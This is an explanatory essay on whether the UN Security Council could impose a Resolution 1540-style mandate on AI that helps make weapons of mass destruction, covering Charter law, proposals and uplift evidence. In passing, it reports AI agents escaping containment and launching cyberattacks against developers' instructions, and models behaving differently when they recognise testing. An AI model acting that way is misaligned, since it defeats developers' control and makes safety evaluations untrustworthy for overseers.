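# A binding UN Security Council mandate on AI misuse, modelled on Resolution 1540

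## What Resolution 1540 does and why it is proposed as a model for AI

On 28 April 2004 the UN Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1540, which requires every member state to pass and enforce laws that keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists, traffickers and other private actors. The Council usually deals with one war or one government at a time, but here it imposed general duties on all states indefinitely, a practice known as Council legislation.

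Some writers now want the Council to issue a 1540-style mandate for artificial intelligence (AI), meaning a binding order to all states to adopt and enforce national laws against a defined danger from non-state actors. The narrowest version would require every state to control AI systems that materially help someone make or use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, together called weapons of mass destruction (WMD). No such mandate on AI appears to exist. Latvia's ambassador, presenting her country's presidency of the Council for November 2026, said that the Council did not intend to establish global regulatory frameworks for AI and that the task remained with the General Assembly, according to Yeni Şafak's *Latvia sets AI focus for first-ever UN Security Council presidency*. UN members disagree about whether the Council should have any role in governing AI, as the Stimson Center's *The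 UN Security Council in the AI Era* also describes.

### How the Council binds states

Under Chapter V of the United Nations Charter, the Security Council has fifteen members. China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States hold permanent seats. The General Assembly, where every member state has a vote, elects the other ten for two-year terms. Decisions on anything other than procedure need nine votes in favour, and any permanent member can veto one by voting against it. A draft that all five permanent members support still needs the votes of at least four elected members.

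The General Assembly can mostly only recommend, but the Security Council can give orders, because all UN members agree in Article 25 of the UN Charter to "accept and carry out" its decisions. The Council's strongest powers are in Chapter VII, which covers threats to the peace, breaches of the peace and acts of aggression. The Council first determines that one of these exists (Article 39). It may then decide on measures short of force, such as cutting off trade or communications (Article 41), and may turn to military action if it considers those inadequate (Article 42). Article 2(7) bars the UN from intervening in essentially domestic matters, but exempts enforcement measures under Chapter VII. This exemption is relevant to a resolution that tells states which laws to pass. Oosthuizen and Wilmshurst (2004), in *Terrorism and Weapons of Mass Destruction*, a legal briefing for Chatham House,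 add that under Article 103 a Chapter VII decision overrides a state's other international obligations.

The preamble to Resolution 1540 describes the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and of the systems that deliver them, as a threat to international peace and security, and it ends with the words "Acting under Chapter VII" of the UN Charter. The Council did not name the article it relied on, which Oosthuizen and Wilmshurst describe as its normal practice. The resolution does not authorise the use of force against a state that fails to comply. The British delegate told the Council before the vote that any enforcement action would need a new decision.

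### The text, paragraph by paragraph

A Security Council resolution has a preamble that gives reasons, followed by numbered operative paragraphs in which the Council decides, requests or calls for something. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 1540 (2004)* has twelve operative paragraphs, and lawyers look at the verb in each to see whether it is binding. States must act when the Council "decides" that they "shall" do something, but the Council is only urging them when it "calls upon" them to do it.

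The resolution's main duties are in paragraphs 1, 2 and 3, all of which are binding. Paragraph 1 forbids governments themselves from giving any form of support to non-state actors that try to develop, acquire, make, possess, move or use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or their means of delivery.

Paragraph 2 requires every state to adopt and enforce laws that prohibit any non-state actor from making, acquiring, possessing, developing, moving or using these weapons, "in particular for terrorist purposes". The laws must also cover attempts, accomplices and anyone who assists or finances the activity. Because the words "in particular" do not limit the ban to terrorism, it also applies to traffickers who want only money.

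With paragraph 3 the Council turned from people to things. States must set up domestic controls over the weapons, their means of delivery and "related materials". They must:

- account for such items and secure them in production, use, storage and transport;
- protect them physically;
- police their borders against illicit trafficking and brokering;
- control exports, transit, trans-shipment and re-export, along with the money and services behind the trade, check who the end users are, and punish breaches with criminal or civil penalties.

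Oosthuizen and Wilmshurst point out that a government has to apply the controls in paragraph 3 to its own establishments and industry as well as to suspected proliferators. The standard is loose because the Council never defined "appropriate effective", the phrase used in paragraph 2 and in each of the four parts of paragraph 3. Each government therefore judges in the first instance whether its own law is good enough.

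Paragraph 4 mixes the two kinds of verb. The Council "decides" to set up a committee of all its members, now known as the 1540 Committee, to report on implementation for no longer than two years. It then "calls upon" states to send the committee a first report within six months. The committee therefore rests on a decision, while the reports that it needs rest, on the wording, on a request. It is easy to get this wrong. The disarmament group behind Reaching Critical Will's *UN Security Council Resolution 1540* describes a resolution that calls upon states to legislate and obliges them to report, which is the text the wrong way round. (The same page records that the Council renewed the committee for two more years in April 2006, through Resolution 1673.)

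Paragraph 5 bars any interpretation of the new obligations that would conflict with or alter the rights and duties of parties to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) or the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC). The same protection covers the responsibilities of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear programmes, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, its counterpart for chemicals.

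The language is weaker from paragraph 6 onwards. The Council recognises that national control lists are useful and calls on states to draw them up where necessary. In paragraph 7 it recognises that some states may lack the laws, experience or money to comply, and "invites" those in a position to help to do so in response to specific requests. States are not obliged to give assistance or entitled to receive it. Paragraphs 8 and 9 call for full implementation of the weapons treaties, work with industry and the public, and dialogue. Paragraph 10 calls for cooperative action against trafficking, which Oosthuizen and Wilmshurst conclude is not obligatory because the paragraph lacks the language of a decision. In the last two paragraphs the Council says it will monitor implementation closely, take further decisions if required, and keep the matter on its agenda.

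The line between "decides" and "calls upon" is not perfectly sharp, since Article 41 of the Charter says the Council may call upon members to apply measures it has decided on. But the difference in practice is large, as shown by Resolution 1887 of 2009, which the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) reprints. In that resolution, the Council reaffirmed Resolution 1540 but did not invoke Chapter VII, and it only "calls upon" states to adopt stricter national controls on exports of sensitive nuclear technology. A resolution on AI could take the same form, and then no government would have to change its laws.

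A footnote defines the terms on which the duties depend. A non-state actor is any person or organisation that carries out activities covered by the resolution without a state's lawful authority. Oosthuizen and Wilmshurst read this as wide enough to include ordinary businesses, such as a company that transports chemical weapons without its government's authorisation. "Means of delivery" are missiles, rockets and other unmanned systems "specially designed" to deliver the weapons the resolution covers. Datan (2005) observes in *Security Council Resolution 1540* that the Council relied on no definition of "terrorist" and made no operative use of the phrase "weapons of mass destruction".

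The definition of "related materials" is broader. It includes materials, equipment and technology that could be used to design, make or use the weapons, provided that a relevant treaty, multilateral arrangement or national control list covers them. Punzi (2024) argues in *New technologies and AI* that dual-use technologies, which have both civilian and weapons uses, seem to fall outside Resolution 1540 because its provisions concern only items with the specific purpose of proliferation. That is a fair description of "means of delivery" but not of "related materials", where the test is what an item could be used for, and Oosthuizen and Wilmshurst state explicitly that dual-use goods are included.

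### The gap in the treaties

In 2004 three major treaties already covered nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. States still needed a resolution partly because a treaty binds only the states that join it. When Oosthuizen and Wilmshurst wrote, the UN had 191 members, while the NPT had some 189 parties, the CWC 164 and the BWC 151. The NPT was close to universal, but India, Pakistan and Israel were important exceptions, and North Korea had announced its withdrawal.

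The treaties also dealt chiefly with states. Under the NPT, the nuclear-weapon states promise not to transfer nuclear weapons "to any recipient whatsoever", which covers a terrorist group as recipient but does not directly address a private firm as seller. The BWC requires its parties to prohibit and prevent the production of biological weapons, though they have never agreed on how to verify this. The CWC went furthest, requiring its parties to extend its prohibitions to persons and companies under their jurisdiction, including through criminal law, and to notify the chemical weapons organisation of the measures they have taken. Resolution 1540 therefore added little on chemical weapons themselves for a state that had fully carried out its CWC duties.

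Controls on means of delivery and related materials were also weak. Informal groups of supplier countries coordinated export controls on these goods, but the groups were small. The Australia Group, which covers chemical and biological equipment, had just over 30 members, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group had 40. A Chapter VII resolution was attractive because it could bind all UN member states at once.

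The Council had legislated in this way once before. In Resolution 1373, adopted after the attacks of 11 September 2001, it treated any act of international terrorism as a threat to peace and security and ordered all states to take a wide range of measures against terrorism in general. Earlier Chapter VII decisions, even those that created the war crimes tribunals for the former Yugoslavia and Rwanda, had responded to particular situations. In Resolution 1373 the Council also noted the close connection between terrorism and the illegal movement of nuclear, chemical and biological materials, and set up the Counter-Terrorism Committee to monitor how states carried out the resolution. Spain told the Council in 2004 that it saw Resolution 1540 as a continuation of the work begun in Resolution 1373.

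### The analogy with AI

Before AI, people looked to Resolution 1540 as a precedent for cyberspace, and the Stimson Center's *The Implementation of UN Security Council Resolution 1540* draws lessons from it for international norms in that field. On AI, Punzi wants the Council to widen the resolution's scope to cover the effect of AI on the development and spread of weapons of mass destruction. Nicolini, in *Reassessing Non-Proliferation in the Age of Autonomous Systems*, wants either an update of Resolution 1540 or a new UN resolution. However, her main subject is AI-enabled weapons such as autonomous drones, and she sets aside how AI might help someone build a nuclear, chemical or biological weapon. The case for using Resolution 1540 as a model relies on claims about AI that are inferred from experience with weapons, since no state has yet had to implement such a mandate on AI.

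Resolution 1540 was adopted because agreements between states did not adequately reach the private actors who posed the danger, and AI presents the same problem. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of work that uses nuclear governance as a model for AI, notes the prominent role of non-state actors in the field. ETV Bharat's *At UNSC Meet, India Flags Risks Of AI Misuse In Conflicts* (2026) reports that India's ambassador told the Council on 24 November 2026 that the potential misuse of AI by terrorists and non-state actors was a matter of grave concern. In 2004, however, the Council was mainly concerned with terrorists and traffickers, whereas with AI the suppliers are private as well. According to Nicolini, nearly all leading models come from the commercial sector. An AI mandate would therefore fall mostly on lawful companies, and the dangerous party would be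 one of their millions of customers.

Resolution 1540 lets trade in dual-use technology, which has both peaceful and deadly applications, continue under supervision. The preamble affirms that non-proliferation should not hamper cooperation for peaceful purposes, and paragraph 3 relies on accounting, export control and end-user checks, whereas paragraph 2 relies on prohibition. Advocates see the same need for AI. But the drafters of paragraph 3 had mostly physical items in mind, and Nicolini stresses that nobody can secure an AI model as they would fissile material or a nerve agent, because people can copy it and share it worldwide at minimal cost. A state would therefore find it harder to account for copies of a model than for drums of a chemical.

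Another reason for a binding mandate is that strict controls in most countries do limited good if a buyer can go to one that has none. Oosthuizen and Wilmshurst list the removal of such safe havens among the main gains from Resolution 1540, if states implement it. This reasoning is, if anything, stronger for AI, because a developer in any country can publish an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify, and users everywhere can have it the same day. This ease of distribution also counts against the mandate, though. Other governments get a second chance to stop smuggled equipment when it crosses borders, but they may get none with a download, so an AI mandate with two or three holdouts could achieve a good deal less than a weapons mandate with the same number.

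The last part of the case for the model is speed. In 2003 President George W. Bush told the General Assembly that the United States would seek a resolution. According to Reaching Critical Will, an American draft was with the permanent members by December, and the Council adopted the final text in April 2004. Treaties rarely move that fast. States began discussing lethal autonomous weapons in 2014, and Nicolini describes negotiators as still working towards a formal ban, with 2026 as the goal. The quicker route is appealing for a technology that changes as fast as AI. But the Council could act quickly in 2004 partly because treaty negotiators had already spent decades defining chemical and biological weapons, and its drafters could use those definitions.

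### Outlawed weapons and lawful products

The first serious difficulty with the analogy is that AI models are lawful general-purpose products, whereas the weapons in Resolution 1540 were already under treaty restraints when the Council acted. The BWC and the CWC ban biological and chemical weapons outright. The NPT leaves some states with nuclear arms but does not allow them to transfer those arms to anyone else. No private person had a legitimate reason to own any of these weapons, so the Council could require a flat prohibition in paragraph 2 without worrying about honest users. People use AI models to translate, write software and do medical research, and a ban on possession like the one in paragraph 2 would make no sense for most models.

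Paragraph 2 also covers some misuse of AI already, because its ban on non-state actors developing biological weapons applies whatever tools they use. *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026) reports that at a Council meeting on 23 September 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, called for agreements banning the use of AI to develop biological weapons. Since 2004, states should have had laws that ban private persons from doing this, and parties to the BWC have accepted the same ban for themselves. But states have no clear duty to control AI models before anyone misuses them. Amodei also asked for common standards for testing models, stronger evaluation and verification, and international reporting of serious incidents, which are closer to such a duty.

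Paragraph 3 is therefore the closer precedent for AI, and it relies on lists that others had written. The Australia Group, for example, already listed corrosion-resistant reactor vessels among the equipment its members control. The Council could refer to "related materials" and let such lists specify them, although Pakistan objected that lists from closed groups could not automatically bind outsiders. Although some software is on export-control lists today, Nicolini reports that the literature finds these regimes necessary but insufficient for AI. The drafters of an AI mandate would have to define the covered capability themselves, meaning the ability of a system that states must control because it materially helps someone make or use WMD. They could not take this definition from a treaty that had already outlawed the product.

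## The proposals, and the danger they are meant to address

Very few people have proposed that the Security Council legislate on AI and weapons of mass destruction, and none of them seems to have published a draft resolution. Two scholars want Resolution 1540 to cover AI, and one of them suggests a new Council resolution on emerging technologies as an alternative. Several well-known people have asked the UN for similar-sounding measures, so it is easy to overcount the supporters. The heads of leading AI companies have asked for international bans and standards without naming a legal instrument.

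### Bringing AI under Resolution 1540

In a five-page paper, Punzi argues that AI can make existing weapons of mass destruction more dangerous and create new ones. She wants Resolution 1540 to name AI explicitly, but she suggests no wording. She also recommends guidelines to help states apply the new provisions. She argues that the resolution already covers some AI, because an autonomous system designed to deliver a nuclear, chemical or biological weapon would count as a "means of delivery". She also cites Resolutions 2325 (2016) and 2663 (2022), in which the Council expressed grave concern that non-state actors might use rapid advances in science and technology for proliferation.

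Nicolini thinks that the present text of Resolution 1540 cannot be read to cover AI. She argues that AI does not disperse a nuclear, chemical or biological agent but only improves the systems that do. She also rejects counting AI as "related materials", since states have always taken those words to mean things like precursors, toxins and specialised equipment. By her account, no state has ever treated AI systems as covered by the resolution.

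Punzi and Nicolini are partly discussing different things. A drone built to spray a pathogen is an unmanned system specially designed for delivery, whether a person or a program steers it, so Punzi is right about that case. Nicolini is right about a chatbot that answers questions about pathogens, because it delivers nothing. But her reading of "related materials" is too hasty. The definition includes listed technology, so if governments put an AI model on a control list, a state could plausibly argue that the resolution's controls applied to it.

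Nicolini's first option is therefore to update the resolution. She would add AI, autonomous systems, machine-learning algorithms and AI cyber tools to its definitions, require national laws on AI-enabled weapons, and have states report on private AI development that bears on national security. The 1540 Committee would get a wider remit to match. This is much broader than a duty to control AI that helps someone make a nuclear, chemical or biological weapon, the danger for which the 2004 resolution is the closest precedent. Punzi goes beyond that danger in a different way, because she also considers whether generative AI could itself become a weapon of mass destruction by spreading disinformation and destabilising politics.

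Governments have also raised the subject at the Council. At a briefing on the 1540 Committee in March 2026, China's ambassador said that AI, gene editing and synthetic biology could be misused for proliferation and called for global frameworks to govern them, according to Xinhua's *China calls for global cooperation on non-proliferation* (2026). In Xinhua's account, he proposed no text and repeated China's opposition to the abuse of export controls in the same statement.

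### A new binding resolution

Nicolini's second option is a new Security Council resolution on emerging technologies. It would define AI-enabled weapons, regulate dual-use software, set norms for human oversight and create international oversight of private AI developers. She writes that it would "require" states to control access to cloud-based computing for training AI, which implies a binding decision. But she sets aside the use of AI to enhance nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, so even this option is not a proposal for a mandate on AI-enabled WMD.

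The idea therefore has to be put together from two sources, Punzi for the danger and Nicolini for the instrument. No author appears to have combined them in a worked-out proposal with duties, definitions and a monitoring body. Critics have had no specific draft to object to, so the lack of such objections is not evidence for or against the idea.

### Bans and standards without a named instrument

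The best-known recent proposals come from the Council's meeting of 23 September 2026, which France convened. *Dario Amodei asks UN Security Council to back a ban* (Stanciuc, 2026), citing the research organisation Security Council Report, reports that it was the Council's first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. Amodei told the Council that misuse of AI and loss of control over it were serious enough for the Council to address, and not only economic or technology ministries.

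He mainly asked for narrow agreements that all countries could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also asked for evaluation and verification systems, which would let states assess the most advanced models and check each other's commitments, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026).

None of this amounts to support for a 1540-style mandate. Amodei made his request to the Security Council, but states could meet it with a treaty, a political declaration or a General Assembly resolution. He asked for an agreement that every country can support, which suggests consent rather than an order that binds countries whether they support it or not. He may well favour a binding resolution, but the accounts of his speech do not show that he does.

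At the same meeting, Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI scientist who co-chairs the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, went further and called for governments to license frontier AI (the most advanced systems) as they license nuclear power, according to Stanciuc's *Yoshua Bengio urges UN Security Council to license frontier AI* (2026). Xinhua reports that he also asked for a common definition of AI incidents, a shared mechanism for reporting them, and international agreements to promote AI that is safe by design. Licensing resembles the controls in paragraph 3 of Resolution 1540 more than Amodei's ban does, because the state would check a product before anyone misuses it. The Council could in principle order every state to set up a licensing system, but Xinhua mentions no such order, and the American delegate rejected any global regulatory scheme, according to The Indian Express'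 *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*.

Bengio was also mainly worried about a different danger, that of losing control of AI. *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council* opens with AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, which had escaped containment and launched cyberattacks contrary to their developers' instructions. A mandate modelled on Resolution 1540 deals with people who misuse a technology. It might also reduce the risk of losing control if it made developers test and secure their models, but the Council would have to impose a different kind of duty to address that risk directly.

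Two other calls sound similar but do not ask for a Council mandate on AI misuse. Semafor's *AI executives make rare collective warning on bioweapons threat* reports that in June 2026 Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind jointly called for laws to stop people from using AI to create biological weapons. A Council mandate would be one way to get such laws in every country, but a parliament can pass them without one. UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked for a legally binding instrument when he addressed a Council debate on conflict resolution and technological change, but according to Yeni Şafak's *UN chief warns AI is transforming warfare, urges action on autonomous weapons*, it would cover lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human control.

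### The argument for a mandate

Punzi and Nicolini begin their case with private actors such as terrorists and traffickers, who have so far lacked the skill and industrial base to make weapons of mass destruction. Punzi argues that new technologies can lower the technical barriers to proliferation, and Nicolini argues that AI in particular lowers many of the barriers that used to hold back non-state groups. Nicolini adds that software crosses borders without setting off existing detection mechanisms. She considers international harmonisation essential to avoid a patchwork of national rules.

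She also explains why other bodies of law are not enough. International humanitarian law applies only in armed conflict, so it cannot stop a private group from acquiring a weapon beforehand. The supplier arrangements for dual-use goods are voluntary and work better for hardware than for software. Nicolini believes these gaps undermine the preventive approach of Resolution 1540.

The speakers who briefed the Council in September 2026 would accept several of these premises. *OpenAI, Anthropic Chiefs Brief Security Council On AI Concerns* (dpa-AFX, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that managing the risks was "ultimately bigger than any one company". Bengio told the Council that the companies admit their products pose catastrophic risks but have no convincing technical solutions. If even the developers think voluntary action is not enough, the case for some kind of legal duty is fairly good.

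Someone can accept that AI helps terrorists, that the danger crosses borders and that companies need binding rules, and still prefer a treaty to a Council order. Bengio himself has argued that countries have a rational interest in an agreement because each wants the others to follow the rules, and he compared this to managing nuclear risks, as Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026) reports. The case for an order also depends on the claims that a few countries without controls would defeat everyone else's efforts and that there is too little time to persuade them. Amodei told the Council that AI might reach what he calls "a country of geniuses in a data center" within one or two years, which would support the second claim. But this is only a forecast, and he heads a company that sells the technology. Nicolini warns that a new Council resolution could itself take years to negotiate.

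Clément Delangue, chief executive of Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available AI models, gave the same meeting reasons for caution. He thought the biggest risk was an imbalance of powerful AI between attackers and defenders and between a few companies or countries and everyone else, and he wanted wider use of open-source tools to correct it. The Indian Express reports that his company had relied on a Chinese model to defend itself against a cyberattack by OpenAI's agents because that model had fewer restrictions than comparable American ones. Defence against a pathogen works differently, but a medical researcher might run into the same problem if a mandate led developers to block most questions about dangerous biology.

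In 2004 the Council also had a known case to point to. That February the Pakistani physicist A. Q. Khan confessed on television to running a network that sold to states' nuclear programmes, as the Stimson Center recounts, and the Council adopted Resolution 1540 less than three months later. The case study in Nicolini's paper is the reported use of an autonomous drone in Libya in 2020, which involved no nuclear, chemical or biological weapon. Punzi cites only one assessment of how much AI helps people make such weapons. In it, OpenAI rated the risk as low in late 2023, meaning that its models gave people about the same information as a search engine. The premise that AI now lowers the barriers to making these weapons therefore needs newer evidence from other sources.

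### What the evidence shows about uplift

Uplift is the measure that matters. It is how much an AI system raises a person's chance of completing a harmful task, compared with their chance without it. A model can answer many questions about biology yet provide little uplift if the same facts are easy to find online or if the hard part is hands-on work.

Much of the public alarm rests on models' scientific knowledge. In their joint statement of June 2026, Amodei, Altman and Hassabis warned that AI systems "outperform PhD-level virologists" on many biotechnology questions, according to Semafor. The International AI Safety Report of 2026, chaired by Bengio with contributions from 100 experts, emphasises that advances in AI's scientific abilities have heightened the threat of new biological weapons, according to Transformer. These are serious judgements from people who know the systems well. But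 a score on virology questions does not measure how much a model would help someone make a weapon, because nobody taking such a test has to make anything.

A trial that Hong and colleagues published in February 2026 measured more directly how much AI helps novices with laboratory work, and it appears to be the only randomised laboratory trial of its kind. The researchers randomly assigned 153 novices to attempt a series of laboratory tasks, either with help from AI models from mid-2025 or with the ordinary internet alone. In the AI group 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, against 6.6% in the group without AI, so taken at face value the models did not help.

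However, these percentages represent very few people. If the two groups were about equal in size, four people finished with AI and five without it, so one person more or less would have changed the comparison. By a standard power calculation, a trial would need about 320 people in each group, four times as many as this one had, to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the 6.6% rate. This trial could therefore have missed an effect large enough to matter to security officials.

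In an analysis they had not planned in advance, the researchers also pooled results across the separate tasks and estimated that a novice was about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task with AI. The interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could make a novice about a quarter less likely to succeed, or more than two and a half times as likely. Relying on only one end of that range would be too generous to one side.

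 The interval is too wide to show either that AI is harmless to novices or that it is dangerous.

Even a much larger trial with these models would settle little about current ones, because the participants used systems from mid-2025 and developers have released stronger models since then. The result also depends on how well novices used the tools, which probably improves with practice. The finding still suggests that strong performance on written questions need not carry over to laboratory work. Showing that newer models have closed this gap would require a comparable trial with 2026 models, and none appears to exist.

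Developers' own assessments are more recent. AI companies set capability thresholds in their safety policies and commit to stronger precautions when a model crosses one. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 without its safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not crossed CB-2, its threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. This assessment is much more worrying than OpenAI's rating of late 2023, although the comparison is rough because the two companies use different scales.

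Anthropic was assessing its own product, and outsiders have to take much of that judgement on trust. Models also increasingly recognise when they are being tested, Transformer reports, citing the International AI Safety Report. This is making testing harder, because a model that behaves differently under test could make an assessment wrong in either direction.

The finding does not contradict the trial, since it concerns a newer model and different people. Hong and colleagues studied novices, while Anthropic was describing actors with money and expertise. If AI mainly helps those who already have laboratories and trained staff, some of the most capable beneficiaries will be governments. A mandate to control non-state actors would not stop a government from using AI in its own weapons programme.

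The words "without its safeguards" are probably the best support for a mandate in this evidence. They suggest that part of the protection comes from measures a company chose to apply. A competitor in a country that does not require them could leave them out, and users could remove them from an open-weight model. A legal duty on every state would address the first problem directly, but it would help with the second only if it applied before the developer published the model.

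Nearly all of this evidence concerns biology. Anthropic's threshold also covers chemical weapons, but the trial and the virology comparison do not, and none of these findings measures how much AI would help a private group build a nuclear weapon. The evidence therefore supports a mandate on biological weapons better than one that treats biological, chemical and nuclear weapons alike.

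## Whether the Council may make general law on AI

The Security Council has only the powers that states gave it in the UN Charter, so even a well-documented danger does not by itself entitle it to legislate. Lawyers disagree about whether those powers include making general law. The dispute arose mainly from Resolutions 1373 and 1540. Neither concerned a general-purpose technology, so any conclusion about AI is an inference from those cases.

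### From a threat to a binding order

Under Article 24 of the Charter, UN members give the Council primary responsibility for peace and security and agree that it acts on their behalf. The Council must respect the UN's purposes and principles, and its specific powers come from particular chapters of the Charter. Only Chapter VII allows it to order all states to adopt measures, so an AI mandate has to start with a finding under Article 39 that a threat to the peace exists.

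The Council would then have to rely on Article 41. That article lists measures such as cutting off trade or diplomatic relations, but not ordering states to pass laws, so defenders of Council legislation have to show that the list is not exhaustive.

If both steps succeed, Article 25 makes the order binding, but UN members promise to carry out the Council's decisions only "in accordance with the present Charter". The international lawyer Stefan Talmon reads this phrase as limiting that duty to decisions within the Council's powers. A government that thought an AI mandate exceeded those powers could therefore argue that it had no duty to comply.

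Article 103 of the UN Charter gives a valid Council order priority over other treaties. In the Lockerbie case of 1992, Libya relied on a convention about attacks on aircraft, but the International Court of Justice found provisionally that Libya's duty to obey the Council prevailed. An AI mandate could create a similar conflict with the Biological Weapons Convention, whose parties promise each other the fullest possible exchange of scientific information for peaceful purposes. A duty to restrict AI assistance with biology might limit that exchange. The mandate would override the promise unless the Council protected existing treaty rights, as it did in paragraph 5 of Resolution 1540.

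Article 2(7) bars the UN from intervening in domestic matters but exempts enforcement measures. A critic could object that a general duty to legislate enforces nothing, since no state has done anything wrong. The better answer is that the Council may act under Article 41 without finding that anyone broke the law, and that a danger that crosses borders is not essentially domestic. But this answer works only if Article 41 covers legislation, so most of the argument depends on Articles 39 and 41.

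### The case for a power to legislate

Paul Szasz, a long-serving UN lawyer, argued in 2002 that the Council had begun to legislate and that this could be useful if done prudently, because treaty-making was often too slow. Eric Rosand also defended the practice in a 2004 article. *The Security Council as World Legislature* (Talmon 2005) sets out the legal case in detail.

Talmon counts a resolution as legislation only if its duties are general and abstract. The Council ordered states to freeze assets in both Resolution 1373 and Resolution 1390, but only the order in Resolution 1373 meets this test, because it covers anyone who commits or attempts terrorist acts. The order in Resolution 1390 covers Osama bin Laden, al-Qaida, the Taliban and their associates.

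Talmon's reading of Article 39 relies on how UN members have used the phrase "threat to the peace". Since the early 1990s the Council and the General Assembly have applied it to the spread of WMD, international terrorism, the use of mercenaries and the violent break-up of states. The judges in the 1995 Tadić case had to decide whether the Council could lawfully create the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, and they treated "threat to the peace" as more of a political concept than a legal one. Talmon adds that Article 1 of the Charter makes preventing threats one of the UN's purposes, so the Council need not wait for a particular conflict.

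The measures listed in Article 41 follow the words "may include", and the Tadić judges held that they are only examples. The one firm requirement is that the measures do not involve force. Talmon also argues that if the Council can make states freeze the funds of people behind one terrorist act, it can make them freeze the funds of everyone who commits such acts.

He also answers the more general complaints. He accepts that the Council is unrepresentative, but argues that this counts just as much against its power to authorise war, which the Charter plainly grants. He answers the complaint that international law rests on consent by saying that every member consented to Article 25. The second answer is weaker, since a state that agreed to obey the Council in emergencies did not obviously agree to a standing legislature.

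### The case against

Talmon cites several writers, including Matthew Happold in a 2003 article on Resolution 1373, for the view that the Council may act only on specific situations and conflicts. The Charter's wording supports this view. Under Article 39 the Council determines the "existence" of a threat, Article 40 deals with "the parties concerned", and each example in Article 41 is a sanction that needs a target. Together, these provisions describe a power to deal with a crisis. A permanent duty on every state, with no offender and no end date, appears to fall outside that power.

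For more than fifty years, the Council's practice also fitted the narrower reading. *The Security Council as World Legislator* (Marschik, 2005) finds that even when the Council administered territories and drew borders in the 1990s, it was dealing with an international conflict in a particular territory.

The other main objection concerns how the Charter divides work within the UN. The General Assembly is responsible for encouraging the development of international law, and even the Assembly can only make recommendations. Under Article 26, the Council draws up plans for regulating armaments and submits them to member states, which may reject them. Daniel Joyner argued in 2007 that the Council exceeded its authority by adopting Resolution 1540. If he is right, the best precedent for an AI mandate was unlawful.

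Talmon's argument that the Council may act against all terrorists because it may act against one group also has a gap when applied to AI. That step enlarges the class of wrongdoers, whereas an AI mandate would fall mostly on lawful developers. Paragraph 3 of Resolution 1540 is a precedent for burdening lawful actors, since it affects lawful suppliers of dual-use equipment, but its own legality is disputed.

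The defenders have the stronger argument on Article 41, because the words "may include" are hard to read as introducing a complete list of measures. The text of Article 39 supports the two sides more evenly, so the answer there depends largely on how states reacted to the first two laws.

### Acceptance by states

Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, interpreters take into account later practice that establishes the parties' agreement on what a treaty means. The Tadić judges relied on the practice of UN members in this way when they interpreted "threat to the peace". So if states treat Council legislation as lawful, their conduct becomes part of the legal argument that it is lawful.

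Talmon reports that 37 states spoke in a Council debate in January 2002, after Resolution 1373, and that none of them objected to the Council legislating for the rest of the world. Even Mexico did not object, although it had earlier complained that the Council overstepped Article 41 when it created war crimes tribunals. The response to Resolution 1540 was more mixed. The Council adopted it unanimously, but several governments, including Egypt and Indonesia, had said beforehand that the Charter did not allow such legislation.

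This is acquiescence, which is weaker than consent because silence is hard to interpret. A government that raised no objection in early 2002 may have accepted the Council's power to legislate, approved only of fighting terrorism, or wanted to avoid a quarrel with the United States so soon after the attacks of 11 September. The International Law Commission, the UN's expert body on international law, concluded in 2018 that silence can amount to acceptance of a practice when the circumstances call for some reaction. Resolution 1373 probably met that condition, but it is still unclear what the silent states accepted.

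When a state ratifies a treaty, it agrees to known terms, often after its parliament has debated them. Acquiescence shows that a state accepts, at most, what the Council actually did. States' silence about the Council's measures on terrorism and WMD therefore gives limited support to a law on AI, and less the further that law moves from those two subjects.

The Council's practice of making general law has not grown much since. Resolution 2178 of 2014 required states to criminalise travel abroad for terrorism, but this stayed close to the subject of Resolution 1373. Wang (2025) concludes in *"Legislative Power" of the United Nations Security Council* that the Council has largely refrained from legislative resolutions over the past decade, having learned from its experience with Resolution 1540.

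Wang takes an unusual middle position, denying both that the Council has become a legislature and that the earlier resolutions were ultra vires (outside its legal powers). He classes them as *détournement de pouvoir*, a French administrative law term for using a power for a purpose other than the one intended, and holds that they still bind. Courts that apply this concept usually treat such misuse as a reason to annul a decision, so his conclusion is hard to defend. If he is right, states must obey Resolution 1540, but the Council has no general licence to repeat it for AI.

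### The limits that defenders accept

Talmon thinks the Council may legislate only if the duties it imposes have a genuine link to the maintenance of peace. For example, it may regulate payments connected with terrorism or the spread of WMD, but not finance in general. He also says that an abstract threat must have a reasonable connection with the use of force.

The Council can lose support when it acts without a clear link to a threat to the peace, as two resolutions on the International Criminal Court show. In Resolution 1422 of 2002, it asked the court to hold off for twelve months on cases against peacekeepers from countries that had not joined the court. The vote was unanimous, but many UN members complained that the Council had identified no threat to the peace. When the Council renewed the request a year later, in Resolution 1487, only twelve of its fifteen members voted in favour.

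Talmon also argues that Article 26 only lets the Council propose plans for arms regulation, so it cannot ban all states from developing or possessing a type of weapon, although it can disarm a particular state whose past conduct makes its weapons a threat. Szasz and some others disagree. A mandate aimed at non-state actors mostly avoids this problem, but the problem could return if the duties extended to the models that armed forces build for themselves.

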